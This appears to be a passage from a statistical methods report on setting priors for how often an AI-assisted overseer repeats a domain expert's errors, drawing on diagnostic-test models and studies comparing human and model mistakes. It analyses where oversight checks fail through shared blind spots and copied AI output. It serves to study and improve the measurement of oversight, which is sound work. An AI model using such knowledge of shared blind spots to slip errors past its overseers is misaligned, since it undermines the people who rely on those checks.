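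Analysts sometimes let the software discard impossible combinations of accuracy and covariance as it runs. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, warn that this can substantially change the priors the analyst meant to use. Suppose an analyst considers expert sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.98 equally likely, sets the overseer's at 0.80, and gives the covariance a uniform prior from 0 to 0.1. The software keeps 80% of the draws with an expert sensitivity of 0.90 but only 16% of those with 0.98, so the odds shift from even to five to one in favor of 0.90 before any data come in. Analysts can avoid this by setting the covariance's range separately for each pair of accuracies and scaling the density so that it integrates to 1 over each range.

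### Why a uniform prior is not neutral

Dendukuri and Joseph use a scaled beta distribution as the prior on the covariance. An ordinary beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters that control its shape. The scaled version runs from 0 to the covariance's upper limit, which the accuracies determine. With both parameters set to 1, the distribution is uniform over that range.

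At the running example's error rates, a uniform prior on covariances from 0 to 0.08 is the same as a uniform prior on q from 0.2 to 1. The average q is then 0.6, three times the rate expected under independence, and there is a 62.5% probability that the overseer repeats more than half of the expert's errors. An analyst may believe that, but should not adopt it by default. Changing the beta parameters to 1 and 3 lowers the average q to 0.4 and the probability of repeating more than half to 24%.

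The implied range of q also depends on the accuracies. An overseer who errs less often than the expert cannot repeat all the expert's errors, so q is at most d/e. If the error rates in the example were swapped, the same uniform prior on the covariance would spread q between 0.1 and 0.5.

It is possible to avoid these limits altogether by describing the overseer with two error rates: q on the items the expert got wrong, and t on the items the expert got right. The overseer's overall error rate is then

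d = eq + (1 − e)t.

The parameters e, q and t can each take any value between 0 and 1, regardless of the other two. Independence would mean q = t, and in the running example t is 130/900, or about 14%. The drawback is that the overseer's overall accuracy follows from the priors on these parameters, so an analyst with good outside evidence about that accuracy must check that the priors together reproduce it.

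### When to allow negative dependence

A prior restricted to positive covariances rules out an overseer who is unusually good at the items the expert gets wrong. The restriction makes sense when the judges work in similar ways. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, for instance, restricts the covariance between two antibody tests to positive values because both measure the same biological process.

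Negative dependence can arise when whatever makes an item easy for one judge makes it hard for the other. In the childhood tuberculosis data that Okkaoglu and colleagues use, a large number of bacteria makes infection easier for laboratory tests to detect but may make a skin test less sensitive. The equivalent in oversight would be an assistant that searches recent publications while the expert works from memory, or one built to look for the flaws experts tend to miss.

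Allowing negative values rarely changes the prior much, because their possible range is small when both judges are accurate. In the running example, a uniform prior over the full range, from −0.02 to 0.08, makes q uniform from 0 to 1 and puts 80% of the weight on positive dependence. If the analyst can't rule out complementary errors, excluding negative values biases the result against the overseer for little benefit.

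### Two tests on 162 refugees

The main worked example of a covariance prior is Dendukuri and Joseph's analysis of 162 Cambodian refugees to Canada who had taken two tests for *Strongyloides*, a parasitic worm. One test looked for the parasite in stool under a microscope, and the other was serology, a blood test for antibodies.

| | Stool positive | Stool negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serology positive | 38 | 87 | 125 |
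| Serology negative | 2 | 35 | 37 |
| Total | 40 | 122 | 162 |

Taken at face value, the stool examination gives a prevalence of 25% and serology gives 77%. Tropical disease specialists at McGill University helped set 95% prior ranges for the tests' accuracy, based on earlier studies and clinical opinion. For the stool examination, these were 7–47% for sensitivity and 89–99% for specificity. For serology, they were 63–92% and 31–96%. Dendukuri and Joseph turned each range into a beta distribution with its mean at the centre of the range and a standard deviation of a quarter of the range's width. They knew little about the prevalence or the two covariances, so they gave all three uniform priors, with the covariances running from zero to their upper limits.

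| Assumption about errors | Median prevalence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.76 | 0.52–0.91 |
| Uniform prior on the covariances | 0.85 | 0.54–0.99 |
| Shared random effect (explained below) | 0.82 | 0.52–0.98 |

When they fixed both covariances at their maximum, the median rose to 0.91, or 0.95 in the random-effect version.

Dependence raises the prevalence estimate because it can explain some of the agreement between the tests. Both tests were positive for 38 people, compared with about 31 expected if the results were unrelated. If errors are independent, only a mixture of infected and uninfected people can produce that surplus, so a fair number must be uninfected. If infected people who test positive on one test are more likely to test positive on the other, dependence can account for part of the surplus, and nearly everyone could be infected. The tests then look less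 accurate, with median sensitivity falling from 89% to 83% for serology and from 31% to 27% for the stool examination.

The data provided little information about the covariance itself. At sensitivities of 0.25 and 0.80, the allowed range of the covariance among infected people is 0 to 0.05, and the posterior median was 0.03, close to the midpoint of 0.025. Fixing the covariances at their prior means gave almost the same medians with somewhat narrower intervals.

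This uniform prior also meant something very different from the one in the running example. The stool examination, which corresponds to the expert here, misses 75% of infections and serology misses 20%, so serology can miss at most 27% of the infections that the stool examination missed. The prior therefore spread q over only 0.20 to 0.27, but moving to the upper end of that range raised estimated prevalence by 15 points.

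The accuracy priors also affected the estimate of prevalence. Specialists differed in how optimistic they were about the specificity of serology. A prior range of 35–70% gave an interval for prevalence of 0.53 to 0.99, and a range of 70–100% gave 0.76 to 0.99. Dendukuri and Joseph were confident only that at least half the refugees carried the infection.

### Separate values for flawed and sound items

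A judge misses a flaw by overlooking something and wrongly flags a sound item by suspecting a problem that isn't there. Because these two kinds of error can have different causes, the degree to which judges share them can also differ. Keddie and colleagues note that most of the literature concentrates on infected people, although other parasites can produce false positives on several tests at once. In oversight, a correct but counterintuitive claim could similarly lead both judges to flag it wrongly.

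A single overall q also doesn't show which class it describes. Suppose 10% of items are flawed, and the expert misses 10% of the flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the sound items. Then about 82% of the expert's errors are false flags. If the overseer repeats 70% of the missed flaws but only 20% of the false flags, the overall q is 0.29, so someone who thought only about missed flaws and answered 0.7 would be far too high.

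Dropping the covariance among sound items is risky when flaws are rare, even if specificity is close to 1. Wang and colleagues drop it in simulations where three tests each have a specificity of 99%, because the covariance then cannot exceed 0.0099. That was reasonable with 40% of people infected. But suppose only 10% of items are flawed, the expert catches 90% of them, and both judges have a specificity of 99%. Going from independent false flags to identical ones then raises the overseer's sensitivity, as measured against the expert's labels, by nine points. The covariance among sound items rises by only 0.0099, while q among those items goes from 0.01 to 1.

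### More than two possible labels

If the task is to say which of six steps contains an error, the prior must also cover r, the probability that the overseer repeats the expert's wrong answer. It equals q times the share of joint errors in which both judges choose the same wrong step. If q is 0.7 and that share is half, r is 0.35. In a version of the running example with several labels, agreement would then be 80.5%, almost equal to the overseer's true accuracy of 80%.

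The two causes of dependence affect r differently. Judges who share a misconception should give the same wrong answer, so r will be close to q. If an item is merely difficult, they may guess differently, and with five equally tempting wrong steps they would agree on only a fifth of their joint errors. A full description of the dependence needs far more numbers. For each true label, a K by K table of possible answers has (K − 1)² free dependence terms, which is 1 for two labels and 25 for six. With one expert and one overseer, there is little prospect of justifying a separate prior for each term.

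### Item difficulty as a shared random effect

The random-effect model in the *Strongyloides* analysis represents dependence with an unobserved "intensity" for each person instead of a covariance parameter. Intensity is drawn from a standard normal distribution and affects both tests. For oversight, the natural counterpart is item difficulty. A judge errs on an item of difficulty h with probability Φ(a + bh), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a sets the judge's general error rate and the slope b sets how strongly difficulty affects errors. The judge's average error rate over all items is Φ(a / √(1 + b²)).

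In the next table, both judges have the same slope, and the value of *a* changes with the slope to keep their average error rates at 10% and 20%.

| Slope b | q | Expert / overseer error rate, average item | Expert / overseer error rate, item two standard deviations harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 10% / 20% | 10% / 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 8% / 17% | 33% / 52% |
| 1 | 0.51 | 3.5% / 12% | 57% / 79% |
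| 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.9% / 6% | 77% / 94% |

The running example's q of 0.7 requires the expert to be almost always right on average items and wrong three times out of four on the hard ones. An analyst who finds that implausible should either lower q or attribute the overlap to something other than ordinary difficulty.

Priors on a and b need to be set together. If a stays at the value that gives the expert a 10% error rate without a random effect, raising b to 1.57 increases the average error rate to about 25%. To account for this, Dendukuri and Joseph chose target values for the two sensitivities and the covariance, solved for the a and b values that produce them, and drew 10,000 samples from the resulting priors to check that the implied accuracies matched the specialists' ranges.

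The random-effect model becomes more useful as judges are added, because it needs only a slope or two for each new judge. The number of covariances grows much faster, since the pairwise values do not determine how often three judges all err together. In the model of Wang and colleagues, three judges require 15 unknowns and five require 63, while the data provide only 7 and 31 free numbers. However, a random effect restricts the pattern of dependence. As Okkaoglu and colleagues point out, one random effect cannot represent two separate correlated pairs, such as two experts with the same training and two overseers with the same assistant. A common slope also cannot represent one judge doing better on exactly the items where the other does worse.

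### When both judges track something other than the truth

The judges may also be accurate about the wrong thing. Dendukuri, Hadgu and Wang developed a model for this situation, using tests for chlamydia, in *Modeling Conditional Dependence Between Diagnostic Tests Due To Multiple Latent Variables*. Tests that rely on different biological phenomena measure different hidden variables, each an imperfect indicator of infection. Two tests that measure the same hidden variable will share errors whenever that variable does not match the patient's true infection status.

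For an expert and an overseer, the intermediate variable could be the textbook answer. Suppose it is right on a share v of items, and the judges give it with probabilities f₁ and f₂, departing from it independently of each other and of whether it is right. The covariance of their errors is then

v(1 − v)(2f₁ − 1)(2f₂ − 1).

The running example fits this account if the textbook answer is right on 92% of items, the first expert gives it 97.6% of the time and the overseer gives it 85.7% of the time. The three-judge independence model estimated those last two figures as the judges' accuracies, and its estimate for the second expert, 83.6%, is how often that expert would give the textbook answer. So the model's estimates measure agreement with the textbook answer rather than with the truth. The method requires only that the three judges' errors be independent, and their errors relative to the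 textbook answer are independent once that answer is known.

Adding more judges with the same training would make the textbook answer easier to infer but would provide no information about v, which is how often the accepted answer is wrong for this kind of item. The prior therefore has to go on v itself. Unlike q, v is a property of a body of knowledge and doesn't depend on which people are in the experiment.

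In *Nonparametric Bayesian inference of item-level features in classifier combination*, Stinson and Kriegeskorte (2025) object to fixing the hidden variables in advance because this assumes that the same causes govern every item. Their model instead infers item-level features from the classifiers' outputs. This requires a much richer set of judgements than one expert and one overseer provide.

### Recent models of human and AI annotation

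Models built for AI annotation use versions of the same ideas. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that must decide whether to accept a provisional label, ask for another review, obtain a new label or send the item for arbitration. The platform keeps a joint probability for whether the label is correct and whether one or more shared biases, such as a preference for longer answers, are active. The model assumes that reviewers err independently given the true label and the biases. It also assumes that there are two possible labels, that the biases stay fixed while an item is reviewed, and that the strength of each bias's effect on each kind of review is known.

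Suppose reviewers pass 80% of correct labels and, without bias, 20% of wrong ones. If a bias in favour of the label makes a wrong label pass more than half its reviews, a method that assumes independence will push the estimated probability that the label is correct towards 1 as reviews accumulate. If the bias raises the pass rate to exactly 80%, the platform cannot use reviews to tell a correct label from a wrong one that benefits from the bias. With a prior probability of 80% that the label is correct and 30% that the bias is active, the joint model's probability that the label is correct levels off at about 90%, however many reviews the platform buys. The remaining uncertainty comes entirely from the prior, and only a different kind of evidence, such as a fresh label that the bias affects less, can reduce it.

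In one set of simulations with a high penalty for errors, three biases and even initial odds, JABER accepted a wrong label in 6.2% of cases, compared with 17.4% for the version that ignored bias. With a lower penalty, JABER sometimes accepted more wrong labels than that version, because it is designed to minimise total cost. Yang and colleagues generated these data from their own model and gave JABER the correct parameters, so the results measure the benefit of knowing the bias. An analyst of an oversight experiment would first have to find out how strong the bias was.

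*Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, which is how to predict the majority verdict of a group of experts, such as five radiologists at a hospital, while consulting as few of them as possible. Its model gives each human or AI judge a set of hidden scores, one fewer than the number of labels, and lets all the scores correlate. The prior on the correlations is the Lewandowski-Kurowicka-Joe distribution, which produces only mathematically consistent sets of correlations. Using hidden scores also avoids the limits described earlier, because two normally distributed scores can have any correlation from −1 to 1 whatever the judges' error rates. In the random-effect version of the running example, the hidden scores correlate at about 0.71, although the errors correlate at 0.42.

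On four image-classification tasks, two of them medical, the method predicted the experts' consensus without error while consulting fewer experts than the alternatives. But Kelly and colleagues define the experts' votes as the truth. Their correlations describe how votes agree, which happens when judges are right as well as when they are wrong, so using those estimates as a prior on shared errors would confuse accuracy with dependence. The correlated Dirichlet model in *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (Trick and Rothkopf, 2021) is for judges who report probabilities instead of a single label. It covers only positive correlations, with independence as a special case.

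### Which form to use

When one expert and one overseer choose between two labels, q is usually the best starting point, with separate values for flawed and sound items. People without statistical training can discuss it as a count of repeated mistakes, and pairing it with t rules out impossible combinations. The analyst can convert q to a covariance later if the software requires one.

The scaled covariance is more convenient when well-supported priors on both judges' sensitivity and specificity already exist, as in the refugee study. *Correlation-adjusted estimation of sensitivity and specificity of two diagnostic tests* (Georgiadis, Johnson and colleagues, 2003) recommends a model with dependence when two tests are only moderately accurate and measure the same biological response. Moderately accurate tests can have a large covariance, and a shared mechanism is a reason to expect one. The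 beta parameters should be chosen by checking the distribution of q they imply, since a uniform prior can imply very different things about q.

A random effect needs fewer parameters when there are several judges and the analyst believes some items are harder than others. If the analyst is worried that the judges share a source that may be wrong, such as a textbook or an AI assistant's verdict, a second hidden variable fits better because the prior can then be placed on that source's reliability. An assistant's verdict is on record, so the analyst can include it in the model directly.

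Okkaoglu and colleagues favour the odds ratio when there are four or five judges and the analyst knows which pairs are dependent. Its logarithm can take any value, so every combination is possible, but sensitivity and specificity are harder to read from the parameters. For cases where the dependent pairs are unknown, they tried priors that pull every log odds ratio towards zero. These worked reasonably well when only one class had dependence, but the fitting often failed to converge when the structure was more complex. With only two judges, such a prior would bring back the independence assumption in a milder form, and the four counts could not correct it.

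## Evidence from shared misconceptions and shared hard items

Two judges who never see each other's work can still make the same mistakes, because some items mislead almost everyone. Researchers have studied this by giving people and AI models the same questions separately and comparing their errors. Their results suggest how much an expert's and an overseer's errors would overlap if the two worked apart, before counting any extra overlap from following the same AI advice. No study compares exactly these two judges, a domain expert and a less expert person with an AI assistant. Since an assisted overseer is something between a second human and an AI model, both human-human and human-AI comparisons are relevant.

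### Trap items

Suppose a share t of the items are traps, on which both judges err unusually often. If their errors are otherwise independent, the covariance between their errors is t(1 − t) times the product of the two judges' increases in error rate on traps, as in the earlier formula for hard items.

In the running example, suppose 8% of items are traps, and the expert is wrong on 80% of them and the overseer on 90%. To keep the overall error rates at 10% and 20%, the expert must be wrong on 3.9% of the other items and the overseer on 13.9%. Both error rates are therefore 0.76 higher on traps than on other items, and the covariance is 0.08 × 0.92 × 0.76 × 0.76, or about 0.043. That makes q about 0.63.

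Counting items gives the same answer. Of 1,000 items, 80 are traps. The expert gets 64 of them wrong, and the overseer repeats about 58 of those errors. On the other 920 items, the expert makes 36 errors and the overseer repeats five. So q depends mainly on what share of the expert's errors are on traps and how often the overseer falls for the same traps. The next table varies both, while keeping the expert's error rate on traps at 80% and the overall error rates at 10% and 20%.

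| Share of items that are traps | Share of expert errors that are on traps | Overseer's error rate on traps | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 90% | 0.30 |
| 4% | 32% | 90% | 0.40 |
| 8% | 64% | 90% | 0.63 |
| 8% | 64% | 50% | 0.38 |
| 8% | 64% | 20% | 0.20 |

In the last row, traps are no harder for the overseer than other items, and its errors are independent of the expert's even though traps cause most of the expert's mistakes.

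Software engineers found in the 1980s that working independently does not guarantee independent errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently developed versions of a program each went through a million tests. The versions failed together substantially more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee had explained a year earlier that this should happen because some inputs are harder for every program, however it is designed.

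### Wrong answers that students and models share

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may pick up people's misconceptions. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, tested this with 3,202 multiple-choice questions on subjects ranging from mathematics to the humanities. Each question had three wrong options and had been answered by at least 50 students. The researchers gave the questions to Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and recorded which wrong option each model chose when it answered incorrectly.

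When the models chose among lettered options, between 49% and 59% of their errors fell on the wrong answer most popular with students. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. When the models instead scored the text of each option separately, the figure was only 39% to 44%, so the overlap with students depends a good deal on how a model gives its answer. Better models made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes were no less like the students'. With lettered options, the largest Qwen model made 435 errors and the smallest made 1,781, but the students' most popular wrong answer accounted for 59% of the largest model's errors and 52% of the smallest's.

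These percentages describe which wrong answer a model gives when it errs. In tasks with more than two labels, they are relevant to r, the probability that the overseer gives the expert's own wrong answer. They don't show whether models tend to err on the questions that students get wrong, which is what q measures.

Even for r, 59% is too high, because students who answer incorrectly don't all choose the most popular wrong answer. Liu and colleagues also report an alignment score, which divides the share of students who chose the model's wrong answer by the share who chose the most popular wrong answer. The largest Qwen model averaged 0.78. If half of the students who got each question wrong chose the most popular wrong answer, the model would match a randomly chosen student from that group 0.78 × 0.5 = 39% of the time, a little above chance. With q at 0.5, r would then be about 0.2.

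Experts differ from students in ways that could move q in either direction. Training corrects many popular misconceptions, which should reduce the overlap with a less expert overseer. But it also removes much plain ignorance, so the remaining errors may be more concentrated on traps.

More recent comparisons are also mixed. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares language models with lay participants on everyday reasoning problems. Altering a single word could change the accuracy of both people and models. In 15 of 22 combinations of problem category and prompt format, the responses of one model, Gemma-4-12b, correlated with individual participants' responses as strongly as participants' responses did with one another. These correlations cover both right and wrong answers, so they can't be used to estimate q, but they suggest that people and models find similar items difficult.

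The expert raters in *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) looked less like the models. Their errors were concentrated on particular things the rating scale measured. Only 15% of the variance in the language models' errors came from this source, and much of the rest came from interactions involving the choice of model and the wording of the prompt. There is little reason to expect errors that change with the prompt to coincide with an expert's. However, the items in that study were entries on a rating scale, not answers that could be flawed or sound.

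### Overlapping evidence on ChatBench

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, measured how much of an AI assistant's evidence people already have. They used ChatBench, a data set in which 643 crowd workers answered exam-style questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. In the part they analysed, 315 workers first answered alone and stated their confidence, which gave 2,199 paired answers.

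Kong and colleagues model the evidence about a question as a collection of cues, such as a physical principle or the memory of a similar problem. The *overlap coefficient* is the share of the AI's cues that the human also has. They estimated it from the workers' stated confidence and from how often each AI answered the same question correctly in up to 50 attempts. The overlap was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and roughly zero in moral reasoning. They suggest that people and AI models rely on the same cues in some subjects and reason more individually in others.

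An overlap coefficient has to be converted before it can be compared with an error correlation or with q. In the model, the correlation between the two judges' evidence is the overlap coefficient multiplied by the AI's signal-to-noise ratio and divided by the other judge's. The AI was the more accurate party on ChatBench. In the running example, the expert is right 90% of the time, a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.28, and the overseer is right 80% of the time, a ratio of 0.84. If the expert takes the AI's place and the overseer takes the worker's, the first ratio divided by the second is about 1.5. The mathematics estimate, an overlap of 0.20, then gives a correlation of 0.30 between the judges' evidence and a q of about 0.37. The physics estimate gives a q of 0.23, and the moral reasoning estimate gives 0.20, the same as if the judges' errors were independent.

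These values are probably too low for experts. The workers were right only 61% of the time on their own, so many of their errors must have been guesses, which match someone else's error only by chance. An expert who is right on 90% of items guesses less. The differences between subjects may carry over to experts better than the values themselves, so an analyst has some reason to choose a higher q for mathematical items than for ethical judgements.

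### Latent correlations from image recognition

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and neural networks classify 4,800 images with noise added to make them harder to recognise. Their statistical model gives each judge, whether a person or a network, a hidden score for every possible label and estimates how strongly two judges' scores correlate when the true label is held fixed. This *latent correlation* was about 0.4 between a person and a network, 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

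To turn these into values of q, suppose each judge has a normally distributed score for each item and errs when it falls below that judge's threshold. In the running example, the expert errs on 10% of items and the overseer on 20%. With a latent correlation of 0.4, both err on 4.4% of items, so q is 0.44. With a correlation of 0.7, both err on 6.9%, so q is 0.69.

The corresponding error correlations are much lower, at 0.20 and 0.41. Two scores can move together while only one crosses its threshold, as when an item is somewhat harder than usual for both judges but only the overseer gets it wrong. An analyst who confused the two scales and entered 0.4 as an error correlation would get a q of 0.68 instead of 0.44.

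The conversion is approximate because the judges chose among many labels rather than applying a single threshold. In a wider comparison across several noise levels and networks, Steyvers and colleagues used latent correlations of 0.33 and 0.62, which convert to q of about 0.39 and 0.62.

The figure for two people is relevant even though the overseer has an AI assistant, because an overseer who reads the assistant's output but relies mostly on their own judgement is closer to a second human than to a second machine. That figure may be too high for tasks that depend on knowledge, since noise in a picture hampers all human eyes in much the same way, while two people's gaps in knowledge may coincide less. The human–machine figure could be too low for language models, because the networks learned from images and labels rather than from large amounts of human writing.

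### Physicians and language models on the same cases

The best evidence on real experts comes from medicine. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) took 2,133 written cases from an online platform for medical professionals, along with 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses submitted by physicians. They asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most probable diagnoses of each case.

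Individual physicians failed to list the correct diagnosis 49% of the time. The models missed it in 34% to 54% of all cases, depending on the model. When a physician had missed it, the models missed it 49% to 69% of the time, so the cases physicians missed were also harder than average for the models. The models still listed the correct diagnosis in 31% to 51% of those cases.

The range of 49% to 69% gives q only for these physicians and models. It would be wrong for an overseer who errs on 20% of items, because most of it reflects how often the models erred in general. The strength of the association might carry over, though. If the lowest figures come from one model and the highest from another, the error correlation is about 0.3 for both models, and the latent correlation is between 0.45 and 0.48. At the running example's error rates, those latent correlations give a q of 0.48 to 0.50.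 Carrying over the odds ratio instead gives 0.42 to 0.45, and carrying over the error correlation gives about 0.55. We can't tell from these data which scale is right, so this study supports a range of roughly 0.4 to 0.55.

Errors in the reference diagnoses could have raised these figures. The person who wrote each case supplied its reference diagnosis, and an expert panel vetted it. If the reference is wrong, a physician and a model who both give the right diagnosis will both be marked wrong, which looks like a shared error. Two perfect judges scored against a key with 5% errors would seem to err on the same 5% of items, for an apparent q of 1. The effect is smaller in the physicians' data because real misses were common. If 5% of the references were wrong in this way, correcting them would lower the error correlation for the most accurate model from 0.31 to about 0.26.

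Newer models still seem to fail on some of the same cases as physicians. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, tested eight physicians and five AI systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on 150 synthetic primary-care consultations in Polish. All five systems chose the wrong main diagnosis in the same eight cases. In seven of them, every physician who saw the case was also wrong. Physicians were wrong 43% of the time overall, so if their errors were independent of the systems' errors, we would expect at most three or four such cases.

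That result fits the trap model, with every judge wrong on the same 5% or so of cases. But seven cases are very few, and selecting cases that all five systems got wrong favors the hardest ones. The reference is also most suspect when every judge disagrees with it. Most of the paper's authors work for a medical AI company whose product was among the five systems.

*AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI models on breast cancers that two radiologists had independently missed. Amoei and colleagues summarise the result as a partly shared blind spot, in which lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. They know of no published study that gives the full two-by-two table of errors for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases.

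### Audits of answer keys

Faulty answer keys could provide a more direct estimate, with the key treated as the expert. Once someone has identified the key's wrong answers, the share of those items on which a model gives the same wrong answer estimates r, or q when there are only two options.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) comes closest to reporting this share. It studies reward models, which score AI replies by how good people would judge them to be. Its method flags a benchmark item as mislabelled when stronger models are more likely than weaker ones to disagree with its label. On the flagged items, one leading reward model agreed with the faulty label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers.

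The 38% is probably too low to use as a general estimate, because the method finds errors by looking for labels that strong models reject. If a benchmark has 100 wrong labels and strong models repeat 60 of them, the search will find mostly the other 40.

The 78% has the opposite problem. Land considers it consistent with contamination, meaning the model had seen the benchmark during training, or with excessive tuning to that benchmark. A model that has memorised an answer key will repeat its mistakes however well it understands the subject. Such repetition is weak evidence of how often a model would share experts' errors on new items with new labels, which it can't have memorised.

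Memorisation is a realistic concern for public benchmarks. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave models only the answer options from medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct the question. The strongest models succeeded for about one question in four. The researchers caution that a model could sometimes infer a question from distinctive options. Accuracy also held up on questions the models could not reconstruct. Even so, an analyst estimating q from a public answer key should at least check whether the match rate is lower on questions the model shows no sign of having seen.

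Other recent audits cannot provide an estimate at all, because they check the key only where models disagree with it:

- Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for faults among questions that all twelve of their main models had missed, and inspected those on which at least eight models gave the same alternative answer.
- *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked statistics exam questions that at most one model had answered correctly, and found two wrong keys.
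- *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined apparent model errors and sorted them into real errors, grading failures and faults in the question or its reference solution.

These are sensible ways to find bad questions with little effort. But if a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, the item counts as correct and nobody rechecks it. It would therefore be circular to treat the results as evidence that models rarely repeat an answer key's mistakes. To estimate q, an audit also has to recheck items on which the model and the key agree.

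### Why a better assistant may not remove shared errors

Giving the overseer a stronger assistant, or one from another developer, may not reduce q much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, compared with 33% and 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. An overseer who switches from one leading model to another may therefore see many of the same mistakes. These comparisons are between AI models, so they can't supply a value of q for people.

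*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports an even closer match among current systems that grade answers. It compares language models with Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities for the permitted verdicts. On the items where Jev was most confident and wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50% expected from independent errors. The vendors' more expensive models repeated those errors too. However, "wrong" here means different from the human raters' label, and a label that several systems confidently reject may be mistaken. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that the raters may have followed unstated conventions.

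A stronger assistant can still help by making fewer errors of every kind. In the medical data, the most accurate model missed 49% of the cases that physicians missed, and the least accurate missed 69%. The error correlation was about the same for both, again assuming that the extreme figures come from the same models, so the better model had a lower q because it made fewer errors overall.

The ChatBench results are more encouraging on this point, because the overlap with workers' evidence was lower for GPT-4o (0.071) than for the weaker Llama model (0.127). A stronger model may therefore contribute more that the human does not already know. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and Kong and colleagues also show that if a model gains cues at random from a fixed pool, its average overlap stays the same however capable it becomes.

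### A range for q

The next table puts the usable estimates on one scale, with the expert wrong on 10% of items and the overseer on 20%.

| Source | Judges compared | q |
|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Crowd workers and AI assistants | 0.20–0.37 |
| Steyvers and colleagues | People and image classifiers | 0.39–0.44 |
| Zöller and colleagues | Physicians and language models | 0.42–0.55 |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Pairs of people | 0.62–0.69 |

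For judges who work separately, a range of 0.3 to 0.7, centred near 0.5, is a fair reading of this evidence. The range excludes the lowest ChatBench values, which come from workers who guessed often. It also excludes independence, at 0.2, and the assumption that the overseer repeats nearly all of the expert's errors.

An actual prior should use a wider range, because no row describes an expert and an AI-assisted overseer. Extending the range by 0.1 on each side, to 0.2–0.8, seems about right. The lower end allows for an assistant that helps on exactly the items experts find hard, enough to cancel the effect of shared difficulty. The upper end allows for experts whose remaining errors are nearly all on traps. If 85% of the expert's errors are on traps and the overseer falls for 90% of those traps, q is close to 0.8. The extra margin is a judgement, as no study measures how large it should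 be.

Where the margin should go depends on the kind of evidence. An analyst who relies mainly on crowd workers should extend the range further upward than downward, because guessing hides shared misconceptions. Evidence from older models justifies a margin on both sides, because newer models make fewer errors, but their remaining errors could be more or less like an expert's. The student study does not justify narrowing the range for q, because it covers only the choice among wrong answers. None of these studies separates missed flaws from false flags, so they provide no basis for giving the two classes different ranges or for assuming that their true values are equal.

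If the overseer and the expert agree on 84% of items and the expert errs on 10%, the narrower range puts the overseer's accuracy between 80% and 88%, and the wider range puts it between 78% and 90%. The counts alone allow 74% to 94%, so the wider range rules out little, but it does exclude the 92.5% that follows from assuming independent errors.

The range for q also depends on the judges' error rates. A latent correlation of 0.48 gives a q of 0.5 in the running example, but only 0.37 if the expert errs on 5% of items and the overseer on 10%. For judges much more or less accurate than those in the example, it is better to start from a latent correlation of about 0.2 to 0.7, which corresponds to the narrower range, and recalculate q from their error rates.

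## Evidence from experts and overseers relying on the same AI output

The prior range of 0.2 to 0.8 for q describes judges who work separately. But the overseer has an AI assistant by design, and the expert may have consulted one too, with or without permission. If both accept the same wrong output, they make the same mistake, even on an item that neither would have found difficult without the AI.

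### How copying creates shared errors

Suppose an AI output is wrong with probability m. The expert adopts it with probability a, the overseer adopts it with probability b, and each otherwise judges the item alone. For now, assume that adoption doesn't depend on whether the output is right, and that the expert's and overseer's own errors are unrelated to each other and to the AI's.

An expert who adopts the output is wrong exactly when the AI is wrong. The expert's error rate is therefore higher by a on items where the AI is wrong than on items where it is right, and the overseer's is higher by b. The AI's mistakes play the same role as trap items, so

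error covariance = a × b × m(1 − m).

If the AI is wrong on 15% of items, the expert adopts 30% of its outputs and the overseer adopts 80%, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.031. With the running example's error rates of 10% and 20%, q is 0.2 + 0.031/0.1, or about 0.51.

Counting items gives the same result. Of 1,000 items, the AI is wrong on 150. The expert copies 45 of those mistakes and gets about eight more of the 150 wrong alone. The overseer is wrong on 88% of the 150 and so repeats about 47 of these 53 expert errors. The expert's other 47 errors fall on items where the AI is right, and the overseer, who usually follows it, repeats only about four of them. (These figures imply that the overseer errs on 40% of the items judged without the AI.)

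The formula applies separately to flawed and sound items. If an assistant misses 25% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of sound items, the same adoption rates produce a covariance of 0.045 among flawed items and 0.011 among sound ones.

If the expert never sees AI output, a is zero and so is the covariance, even if the overseer copies everything and so has the AI's error rate. This assumes that the expert's own errors are unrelated to the AI's, which would be false if the two shared misconceptions.

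### Experts who consult AI only when unsure

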